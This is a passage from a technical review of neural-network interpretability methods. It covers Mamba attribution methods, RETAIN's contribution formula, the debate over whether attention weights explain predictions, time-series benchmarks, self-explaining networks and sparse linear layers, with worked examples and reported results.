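| Ranking frames: READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |
| Ranking frames: MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| Ranking frames: random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 |
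| Ranking patches: READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| Ranking patches: MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| Ranking patches: random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |

READ clearly beats random rankings. Compared with MambaLRP, it is slightly better at finding important frames in two of the three collections, but worse at finding important patches in all three.

Trędowicz and colleagues also found that other methods tend to rank the first frame highest. In 300 Kinetics clips, this happened in 67% of MambaLRP's maps and 28% of READ's, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They attribute this to the backward scan, which processes the first frame last, so its contribution decays least. A map that favors that frame can still be faithful, since the decay is part of the model. On Something-Something, MambaLRP favors the first frame and READ doesn't, yet MambaLRP does better in the deletion test.

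In another experiment relevant to the frozen coefficients, they processed one clip using internal values saved from a second clip, for 40 pairs in each of two collections. The model predicted the second clip's class in 88% and 92% of pairs when they swapped in only the gates, but in 2% and 0% when they swapped in only the scan's coefficients.

They conclude that their method keeps the part of the block that determines the class, because it multiplies each contribution by the gate. But the method treats the gate as a fixed number and doesn't trace which frames set it. The coefficients also matter, because swapping them reduced the correlation with the first clip's original logits from 1 to about 0.3, and the output no longer resembled that of either clip.

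### Exact splits that fail to predict interventions

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tests how exact its explanations are. Its method explains VMamba, an image classifier that scans patches in four orders. The method divides up the difference between the logits for an image and a reference image, such as a plain rectangle of average colour. The shares add up to that difference almost to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

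The reference plays much the same role as the origin in the ISAN. Changing it from average colour to black left the sum exact, but the new map had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the old one. The map also depends on the rule for dividing up products, since two exact rules for passing shares back through the scan's memory gave maps with a correlation of 0.54. In the convolution layers, changing one setting raised the deletion score from 2.79 to 4.10 without affecting exactness.

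With the better setting, the method scored 4.16 on new images, against 3.88 for MambaLRP. The lead almost disappeared when Kakati and Puhan blurred the removed pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour.

They then replaced one internal mechanism at a time, such as the scan's memory in one block, with its value for the reference image. If the shares measured effects, replacing mechanisms with larger shares should have changed the logit more. The rank correlations between share and effect ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. With references made of random noise, memory across the whole network had a 30% share of the logit difference, but blocking it raised the logit by 29% of that difference.

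These interventions changed internal mechanisms, so they don't contradict the good deletion scores for pixels. The shares agree with the interventions to within 0.14% when the reference is almost identical to the image and the convolution setting is zero. They disagree when the changes are larger and several factors that multiply each other change at once.

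## Recurrent networks that explain themselves through attention

In most recurrent networks with attention, the attention layer averages hidden states, so a large weight on step 5 may reflect anything the network read up to that point. In *RETAIN*, by Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), the recurrent layers only compute the weights, which multiply a linear transformation of the inputs instead of hidden states. The prediction therefore splits exactly into a contribution from each input, as it does in the ISAN, but the weights also depend on the inputs.

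### RETAIN's contribution formula

Choi and colleagues built RETAIN to predict heart failure from health records. A record is a series of visits, and each visit has a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The vector x(j) has a 1 for every code recorded at visit j and a 0 for every other code. The network multiplies it by a matrix E, which has one column per code:

v(j) = E·x(j)

So v(j) is the sum of the columns for that visit's codes, and nothing from other visits enters it.

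Two recurrent networks then read these vectors backwards, from the latest visit to the first. The first network produces one weight per visit, a(j). A softmax makes these weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The second network produces a vector b(j) for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1, which multiplies v(j) entry by entry (written ⊙). The read-out is linear, with weights w and a constant d:

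logit = w·[a(1)·b(1)⊙v(1) + … + a(T)·b(T)⊙v(T)] + d

Because each v(j) is a sum over codes, the logit is one too. The contribution of code k at visit j is

a(j)·w·(b(j)⊙E(k))

where E(k) is the column for that code. If the input is a measurement and not a yes-or-no code, the formula also multiplies by its value.

Suppose w is (2, 1), d is −3, and a patient has made two visits.

| | Skin disorder | Heart valve disease | Irregular heartbeat |
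|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Column of E | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Visit weight a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vector b | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Contribution | −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The irregular heartbeat contributes 0.8·(2·0.5·1 + 1·0.25·2) = 1.2. The contributions add up to 2.7, so the logit is −0.3 and the predicted risk is about 43%.

Choi and colleagues also treat the visit with the largest weight as the most influential, which is less safe. If both visit weights were 0.5 and the b vectors were (0.2, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), every contribution in the table would stay the same. Scaling a up and b down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged, so only the product has a fixed meaning.

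### Accuracy on heart failure

The health records came from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, and covered 263,683 patients and about 14.4 million visits. Of these patients, the heart failure experiment used 3,884 who developed the disease and 28,903 matched controls who did not. It used the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the same date for the controls.

Choi and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. RETAIN scored 0.8705 and an ordinary two-layer GRU 0.8706, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 for each. A recurrent network with the usual attention over hidden states scored 0.8624. Constraining the architecture did not measurably reduce the AUC on this task, although RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the training data and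 the GRU about 10.

Logistic regression scored 0.7900, but it received a single count per code across all visits and so had no information about timing. None of the baselines was a linear model with separate counts for recent and older visits, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from timing alone.

### What the formula holds fixed

The contribution formula treats the weights a and b as constants. Choi and colleagues say this and compare the fixed weights to a doctor's attention. But two recurrent networks compute a and b from the same codes whose contributions the formula calculates, so deleting one code can change the weights on all the others.

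In the example, deleting the irregular heartbeat should lower the logit by its contribution of 1.2, which would reduce the risk from 43% to 18%. Suppose, however, that without this code the first recurrent network gives both visits a weight of 0.5, while b stays the same. The skin disorder then contributes −0.25 and the valve disease 1.0. The logit falls by 1.95 and the risk drops to about 10%. In general,

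change in logit = −(contribution of the deleted code) + (change in the contributions of all remaining codes)

The first term is the direct effect, and the whole expression is the total effect. RETAIN's explanation gives only the first term.

Two demonstrations in the RETAIN paper show that the second term can be large. Both use one test-set patient, who had skin problems for some time and then heart problems. The contributions look sensible, with little from the skin codes and a lot from the recent heart codes, and the predicted risk is 24.7%. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0%. The sum in RETAIN's formula doesn't depend on order, so the risk would not have changed if each visit had kept its weights. The entire drop comes from changes in those weights, which the explanation holds fixed.

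In the second demonstration, Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record. The drugs' contributions were negative, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit shrank even though those codes were still there. The predicted risk fell to 21.7%. They take this to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. But the experiment changed only a record, so it supports a conclusion about the model rather than the drugs.

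The same limit affects a later use of the design. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for 12 people with diabetes. They dropped RETAIN's backward reading of the data because it brought no benefit. They concluded from the contributions that the model does not use values more than an hour old. But those values also enter the recurrent networks that set the weights on recent values, so they could affect the forecast even when their own contributions are near zero. Replacing the older values and measuring the change in the forecast would show whether the model uses them.

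### Separate hidden states for each variable

RETAIN avoids hidden states in its sum. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, kept them but separated them by variable. In their IMV-LSTM, every input variable has its own hidden vector. One attention layer averages each variable's hidden vectors over time, and a second gives each variable a weight p(n). The network also computes a separate forecast m(n) from each variable's history, and the mean forecast is

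forecast = p(1)·m(1) + … + p(N)·m(N)

where the weights p add up to 1.

The design has two versions. IMV-Tensor amounts to a set of parallel LSTMs, one per variable, while IMV-Full computes its gates from all the variables together. Guo and colleagues argue that IMV-Full still keeps the variables separate because the gates only rescale the hidden vectors. But the scaling factor carries information about the other variables. A high temperature could shrink the hidden vector for wind, and the forecast "from wind" would then depend on temperature.

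They also call RETAIN's contribution coefficients biased, arguing that attention built on hidden states mixes all the variables. This is only partly fair. RETAIN's weights do come from such hidden states, but they multiply the codes of a single visit. IMV-LSTM has a similar problem. Its softmax compares the histories of all the variables, so changing one variable changes the weights on the others' forecasts, even in IMV-Tensor. The weights p also have no sign, and a variable can have a large weight while its own forecast hardly ever changes.

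Guo and colleagues acknowledge that raw attention values are hard to interpret. On data from a power plant, each variable's attention values varied so widely across examples that the variables were difficult to rank. Their training procedure therefore learns one overall importance score for each variable while it trains the network.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as an explanation. They worked mainly on language tasks with a simple recurrent network and an attention layer, according to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023). They first compared attention weights with gradients and found that the two did not necessarily correlate strongly. They then searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

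The first result is expected if the attention weights apply to hidden states and the gradients to words. The gradient for a word includes its effect through every later hidden state, while the attention weight at that position applies to only one hidden state. The disagreement shows that readers can't treat the attention weight as the word's total effect, but it doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong.

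To illustrate the second test, suppose the read-out scores the hidden states at three words as 2, 2 and −1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produce a logit of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Such cases arise easily in recurrent networks because neighbouring hidden states often contain nearly the same information.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace treated each attention weight as free, detached from the parameters that compute it. In the example, if the first two hidden states are identical, an attention layer that scores each hidden state by the same rule must give them equal weight, so it could not produce 0.8 and 0.1. It could produce those weights if the hidden states differ in a way that the read-out ignores. The search doesn't distinguish the two cases, so it may find alternatives that the trained network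 could not have produced for any text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also offer a small diagnostic network for judging whether a set of attention weights is valid.

Their second reply is that attention offers an explanation, and nobody needs to claim that it is the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses attention to mark the relevant sentences of a legal case, repeats this argument.

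This reply is right about the model. An attention weight of 0.8 on the first hidden state correctly describes the network that computed it, even if other weights would give the same prediction. The same is true of the linear weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) on identical inputs. Jain and Wallace's search instead undermines the inference that the second word contained less evidence than the first. Neither argument settles how far a weight on a hidden state reflects the importance of the word at that position.

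In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed tokens in order of importance and measured how soon the model's decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that ranking tokens by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by attention alone.

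The reason is simple when the read-out is linear. The logit is the sum of a(t)·V·h(t) over all steps, so its gradient with respect to a(t), with the other weights fixed, is V·h(t). Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives a(t)·V·h(t), which is exactly the contribution of step t. In the three-word example with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the third word has by far the largest weight, but the product also shows that it lowers the score by 0.8.

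The criticism led to several changes in design. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparser attention, guided training and word-level training objectives, and reports that other researchers asked why attention is needed as an explanation when saliency methods exist. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeLELSTM*, cite the dispute as one reason to avoid attention. They run an ordinary LSTM alongside one with a separate hidden state for each variable, and use least squares at every step to approximate the ordinary hidden state as a weighted sum of the separate ones. The network predicts from this approximation, so the weights are part of its computation, but they still change with the input. Wang and colleagues judge the explanations by their agreement with domain knowledge, which measures plausibility.

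### Tests against known answers

Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied classification tasks where the label depends on one small segment of the input. They found that ordinary training can produce attention models that are accurate but fail to attend to that segment, and that methods that encourage sparse attention helped.

In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) did something similar for forecasting. They generated ten datasets of interacting series from known rules and compared the rules with the attention weights of four models: IMV-LSTM, seq2graph and DA-RNN, which have recurrent layers, and TCDF, which uses convolutions. They did not include RETAIN.

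| Model | Rule behind the data | What the attention weights showed |
|---|---|---|
| seq2graph | Five series, each depends only on itself | 0.18 to 0.22 for every pair of series |
| TCDF | Two series, each depends only on the other | One series as the source of both: the first in 70% of runs, the second in 30% |
| DA-RNN | Five series, all depend on the first | Nearly equal weights |
| IMV-LSTM | Five series, each depends only on itself | Correct, with high confidence |
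| IMV-LSTM | Two series, each depends only on the other | Correct, with low confidence |
| IMV-LSTM | Four series, two of which switch between rules | Correct for two, wrong for the two that switch |

Seq2graph's forecasts were satisfactory, but its weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal weights of 0.2 for the five series, which would explain nothing. IMV-LSTM had the lowest forecasting error on most of the datasets and was the only model with mostly correct weights.

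All three recurrent models did badly at identifying which time steps mattered. For the five independent series, the values three and seven steps back determine the next one, but seq2graph put its weight near the beginning of the ten-step window and IMV-LSTM near the end. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layers are responsible. This is plausible because the last hidden state of a forward network has received information from the whole window, so attention can concentrate there wherever the useful input was. Seq2graph's encoder also reads the window backwards, finishing at the beginning, which could explain why its weight fell there. Recurrence can't be the only cause, however, because the convolutional TCDF also got the time lags wrong in almost every experiment.

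As in other tests on synthetic data, a weight that doesn't match how the data were generated may still describe the model correctly. When two series generate each other, for instance, past values of the first can also help predict its future, because they influence the second series, which then influences the first. Barić and colleagues raise a similar point about a series that alternates between a few values. A model can predict it perfectly by copying an old value, without learning the underlying rule. IMV-LSTM's weights became more accurate as this series became chaotic and copying stopped working.

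Post hoc methods have trouble with such data too. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), which also planted informative features at known positions, found that saliency methods could generally identify the right time steps but not the right variables within a step. Their results were often similar to random ones.

Two members of the Barić group have since used the benchmark to test a model without attention, in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (Barić and Horvatić, 2026). The model multiplies every past value in the window by a coefficient and adds up the results. A convolutional network computes the coefficients for each window, and unlike attention weights they can be negative. For one of the five independent series, the model's coefficients at lags three and seven were 0.499 and 0.501,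 when both should be 0.5. In another dataset, it estimated a true coefficient of −1 as −0.94. Its forecasting error was lower than IMV-LSTM's on seven of eight datasets.

These explanations are much better than any the attention models produced, but the test favors the model because most of the rules are weighted sums of past values. Barić and Horvatić acknowledge that an ordinary linear model would be preferable for the simplest data of this kind. Like RETAIN, their network also computes its coefficients from the same inputs it multiplies by them. This is a problem when the coefficients change a lot from one window to the next, though not when they barely change, as in the five independent series.

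### Attention in clinical models in 2026

Real hospital data have no known rules to compare explanations with, so researchers use deletion tests instead. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports one on about 75,000 intensive-care records from two public databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than a week. Yeo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, then averaged the change in the prediction over different numbers of replacements.

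Four of the five models have attention scores to test. Three are transformers, which rely on attention throughout, and the fourth, HyMaTE, combines transformer and Mamba layers. None is an LSTM or GRU, so the results apply more to attention in clinical data than to RETAIN itself. Higher numbers mean the method found measurements with more effect on the prediction.

| Ranking method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | STraTS |
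|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Rescaled gradients (TSR) | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Yeo and colleagues' method | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.016 |

Attention beat random selection on all four models, by a factor of about 25 on two of them but only about two on STraTS, so the weights contain information about what these models depend on. Rescaled gradients beat attention on all four models, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input, beat it on three. Attention beat TimeSHAP, which measures the effect of leaving inputs out, on three models.

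Yeo and colleagues' own method groups the model's internal activity into reusable clinical patterns, then selects those that matter for each patient. They trained the selector partly to choose patterns whose removal changes the prediction, so its high scores on a removal test are less surprising.

Attention's rank among explanation methods also depends on the task. For the plain transformer's predictions of death on MIMIC-III, attention scored 0.100, ahead of rescaled gradients at 0.088 and integrated gradients at 0.086. When Yeo and colleagues applied the same model to MIMIC-IV patients without retraining it, attention stayed at 0.097 while both gradient methods fell to about 0.045. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that had chosen its explanation method on the first set of patients could not have known from the predictions that the gradient rankings had become much less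 faithful.

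## Self-explaining networks, where the linear weights change with each input

RETAIN multiplies each input by a coefficient that it computes from the same inputs, and nothing in its training limits how much the coefficients change when the input does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network of the same general form with a penalty on such changes. The score for a class is

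f(x) = θ(x)ᵀ·h(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x)

One network turns the input into a short list of numbers, h(x), called concepts. For a handwritten digit, a concept might measure how strongly the image contains a diagonal stroke. A second network computes new relevance weights, θ(x), for each input. A concept's contribution is its value times its relevance weight. In the simplest version, h(x) = x and the concepts are the inputs themselves.

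In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) relate self-explaining networks to varying-coefficient models, an older kind of regression whose coefficients change smoothly with another variable, such as time. If that variable is separate from the inputs, changing an input doesn't change the coefficients, so each coefficient gives its input's total effect. In a self-explaining network, changing one input can change all the relevance weights.

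### Why the linear form guarantees nothing

Almost any function fits this form, however complicated it is. Take h(x) = x and define the relevance weights as

θ(x) = f(x)·x / |x|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. Then, for every x except zero,

θ(x)ᵀ·x = f(x)·(xᵀ·x) / |x|² = f(x)

The contribution of input i is f(x)·xi²/|x|², so its share of the score depends only on how large the input is compared with the others, not on how f uses it. For example, if f(x) = x1, the function ignores x2, but x2's share of the score is still x2²/|x|².

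| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 3 | |
| Relevance weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Contribution | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fall in score if the input is set to zero | 1 | 0 | |

The contributions add up exactly to the score of 1, but 90% of it goes to an input that has no effect.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any deep network. Their formal definition therefore adds conditions. The concepts must be few and interpretable, the function that combines the contributions must treat them separately and increase with each one, and the relevance weights must be stable. Stability means that for inputs x close enough to x0,

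|θ(x) − θ(x0)| ≤ L·|h(x) − h(x0)|

However, L can be different for every x0 and as large as necessary. The misleading relevance weights in the table change smoothly with the input, so they satisfy this condition everywhere except at zero. The formal definition doesn't exclude them, so the training procedure has to.

### The three terms of the loss

Training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ·|∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·J(x)| + ξ·concept loss

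The first term is the usual classification loss. The constants λ and ξ set the strength of the other two.

In the second term, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts. If the relevance weights were constant, an input could affect the score only through the concepts, and the gradient would be θ(x)ᵀ·J(x). The penalty measures the rest of the gradient, which comes from changes in the relevance weights. For the function in the table, the gradient is (1, 0) and the relevance weights are (0.1, 0.3), so the penalty is the length of (0.9, −0.3), or about 0.95. Relevance weights of (1, 0) give the same score with no penalty.

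The penalty works in this example, but a function can have a penalty of zero without being simple. A deep ReLU network without bias terms is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are switched on, so its score there is exactly its gradient times its input. Setting θ(x) to the gradient makes the network self-explaining, with a penalty of zero almost everywhere, but the regions can be tiny and the relevance weights can jump from one to the next. The explanation is then the same as gradient times input, a common post hoc method.

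The third term is for learned concepts. It trains h as part of an autoencoder, whose decoder reconstructs the input from the concepts, and it encourages each input to use only a few concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want concepts to preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have an immediate meaning for people. No term in the loss enforces the last requirement. Instead, they show users the training examples with the highest values of each concept, and users have to work out what the examples have in common.

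### The original experiments

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one relevance weight at a time to zero and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They correlated these drops with the weights. They compared their model with LIME and SHAP on several small tabular datasets, and tested learned concepts on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report the correlations only in plots.

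They consider this test more reliable than deleting pixels because they can remove a term from the model cleanly. But like any deletion from a linear read-out, it measures only the term's direct effect on the score. In the table above, removing x2's term lowers the score by 0.9, which matches the explanation, but changing x2 itself leaves the score the same.

To test stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximises

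|change in explanation| / |change in concepts|

For the self-explaining network, the explanation in this formula is θ(x) alone. For the post hoc methods, it is the list of importance scores, and the denominator is the change in the input. The self-explaining network was much more stable than the post hoc methods on every dataset they plotted. They could use gradients to search for its worst case, but had to search for LIME's with only 40 trials and for the other methods' with 200. The weaker searches should make the post hoc methods look more stable than they are, which makes the result more convincing.

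On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% with λ = 0 to 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest penalty tested. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy as well. With default settings, the model scored 82.02% on COMPAS, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. It scored 78.56% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

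### Attacks on the concepts

The stability penalty constrains θ but not h. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for small changes to an image, at most 0.3 per pixel, that would move its concepts towards those of a different digit without changing the prediction.

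In the main example, the attack altered an image of a 9 so that its concepts were close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. The attack also worked across the test set. Typically, an altered image's concepts were closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unaltered image's concepts were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

The relevance weights barely changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the image were a 2. This suggests that the concepts had little influence on the decision. If the concepts of a 2 combined with the relevance weights of a 9 still produce a 9, the second network may be doing most of the classification by itself, much as θ did in the formula f(x)·x/|x|².

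The attack also exposes a flaw in the stability measure. If the concepts change a lot but θ barely changes, the ratio is near zero, which counts as excellent stability. Yet a user who sees both the concepts and the relevance weights would consider the explanation very different.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that uses the distances between an image and 15 learned prototypes as its concepts. Its final weights are constant, so by the same measure it is perfectly stable. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards it was closest to a prototype of a 0, at 0.94, although the network still labelled it a 2. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept network on such altered images or limiting how fast h can change with the input.

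An attack of this kind shows that explanations can go wrong under deliberate manipulation, but not how often they do on ordinary images. A limit of 0.3 is also large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because some pixels could then change by as much as 30% of the full range.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2020), graduate students Elbaghdadi, Hussain and two colleagues rebuilt the model from the original paper, partly because the unofficial public code seemed to have a major bug. Their version reached similar accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but a stronger penalty reduced accuracy significantly more than the original paper had reported.

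They could not reproduce the quality of the explanations. Examples with a sensible explanation were hard to find and were not representative of the rest. They judged this by inspection, without a measure or a panel of users, and they caution that more experiments are needed before dismissing the original results.

They attribute much of the problem to how the design presents concepts. For instance, the images with the lowest values of a concept could suggest a different meaning from those with the highest. One concept can also mix several properties, such as thickness and roundness. They replaced the autoencoder with a variant that encourages concepts to vary independently, and illustrated each concept by changing its value and decoding the result. This made concepts easier to interpret, but some still overlapped.

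*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, an undated project report, makes similar criticisms and uses two autoencoders. One learns style, such as the slant of a digit, so that the other can encode what distinguishes the classes. Accuracy stayed about the same. Images decoded from slightly altered concepts looked better than those from the original design, but the report found no clear improvement in how distinct the concepts were.

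### Q-SENN's return to constant weights

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, dropped the input-dependent weights. Their model classifies an image from 50 learned features, and each class uses five of them on average. Every weight is α, −α or zero, with the same α throughout the model, so a feature counts for a class, counts against it, or is irrelevant.

They first train an ordinary network, select 50 of its features and fit a sparse linear layer to them. They keep only the largest weights, enough for five per class, and round them to α or −α. They then freeze this layer, train the rest of the network to fit it, and repeat the cycle several times.

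Constant weights rule out the formula f(x)·x/|x|², but the features could still perform the whole classification. With one feature per class, any classifier could be written this way, because the features could be the class scores. Q-SENN uses fewer features than classes to prevent this. With 200 bird species, each feature has a nonzero weight for 20 species on average, so it can't identify just one of them. But it could still group unrelated species as part of an arbitrary code.

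The table gives results for ResNet50, a standard image network, on photographs of birds (CUB-2011) and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In TravelingBirds, the background indicates the species during training but not during testing.

| | Ordinary network | Q-SENN | Q-SENN without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CUB-2011 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.3% | – |
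| Accuracy, TravelingBirds | 39.4% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Features that are either on or off, CUB-2011 | 15% | 80.4% | 53.2% |
| Alignment with bird attributes, CUB-2011 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Q-SENN loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and relies much less on misleading backgrounds. Its alignment, a measure of how strongly the features respond to attributes that people have labelled, such as wing colour, is higher than the ordinary network's. This is some evidence that the features are not an arbitrary code. But rounding the weights, which makes them easier to read, lowered alignment from 3.1 to 2.2.

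Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried to name the features automatically with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. When they used the human labels to rank all the bird attributes by how well each fitted a feature, CLIP's suggestion came 43rd on average. A random choice would come about 157th, so the suggestions are better than random but often miss the best name. They state that measuring how interpretable the model is for people would still require experiments with people.

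### Uses and tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use input-dependent weights where the inputs have clear meanings. *CoxSE*, a 2026 article on survival analysis, uses them to estimate how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of an event over time. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) uses them to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The model uses its 13 inputs, such as signal strength and the load on each station, directly as concepts, with an added constant.

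In a simulation with three phones and three stations, the self-explaining network without the constant had an average return of 1.805 over 15 episodes, practically the same as an ordinary network's 1.803. A simpler rule-based method averaged 1.428. Returns fell as Nowosadko and colleagues strengthened the stability penalty.

To validate the explanations, they were averaged over many decisions and compared with three post hoc methods. They correlated strongly with DeepLift and gradient times input, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP. The agreement with gradient times input is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the penalty trains θ(x) to match the gradient when the concepts are the inputs. Replacing individual inputs and measuring how the decisions change would be a more independent test.

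*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) examines a related family, self-explaining networks for graphs such as molecules. It shows that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss this. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise in ordinary training. The paper proposes a metric that reliably detected them in both settings.

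## Linear classifiers on deep features, from sparse layers to prototypes

Q-SENN gives each class about five constant weights on features that a deep network has learned. Several other designs also put a readable last layer on top of features that nobody specified. The contributions add up exactly to the score, as they do in NeuroView-RNN, but a reader also needs to know what each feature responds to. These designs explain the features using synthetic images, patches of training photographs or names, any of which can be wrong.

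### A sparse layer on a trained network

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and its last layer has one weight per number for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about two million in all. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the rest of the trained network but replaces this layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero.

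They fit the new layer with the elastic net, which penalises both the squares and the absolute values of the weights. For a single numerical output, it minimises

(1/2N)·Σ(β·x + β0 − y)² + λ·[(1 − α)·½·Σβj² + α·Σ|βj|]

The first sum runs over the N training examples, each with features x and target y, and the other two run over the weights βj. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two terms. For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error.

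The absolute-value penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the squared penalty spreads the weight evenly over identical features, whereas the LASSO may weight them arbitrarily.

Wong and colleagues fit a series of classifiers with decreasing values of λ, from one with no features to a dense one. They then pick the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are enough.

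To check whether a few features capture what a layer does, they also remeasured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text.

| Task | Dense layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse layer | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten types of scene | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
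| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

The sparse layer lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on ImageNet and by six on scene classification, but raises it on insult detection. The largest weights of a dense layer can be badly misleading, as they are in the sentence classifier. The dense layer's top five features alone do little better than chance, and removing them lowers accuracy only from 91.5% to 91.3%. Removing the sparse layer's top five lowers accuracy to 50.9%.

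The sparse layer is a new classifier, so its weights don't necessarily explain the original one. Wong and colleagues tested this with a version of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without relying on words for religions, nationalities and other identities. In the sparse layer, identity words made up 43% of those associated with the features for "not toxic". These words apparently made the model more likely to classify a comment as harmless.

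Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments confirmed this. The prediction changed to "not toxic" in 74.4% of cases for the sparse model and 62.2% for the original dense model. This experiment measures the word's total effect on the prediction, not just a term in the last layer. But the change for a single comment may be small. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and ends between 0.45 and 0.49, with the threshold at 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the change is due to the identity word.

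### What people can predict from five features

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour from its last layer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw five features that the classifier used for one class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image generated to activate it strongly, with the feature's weight underneath. Without seeing the name of the class, the workers chose which of three photographs matched the features best. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

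Wong and colleagues used 2,000 tasks, ten for each of 100 classes with each of the two types of layer. Up to five workers answered each task, and the researchers took the majority vote, weighted by confidence.

| | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Correct photograph belongs to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
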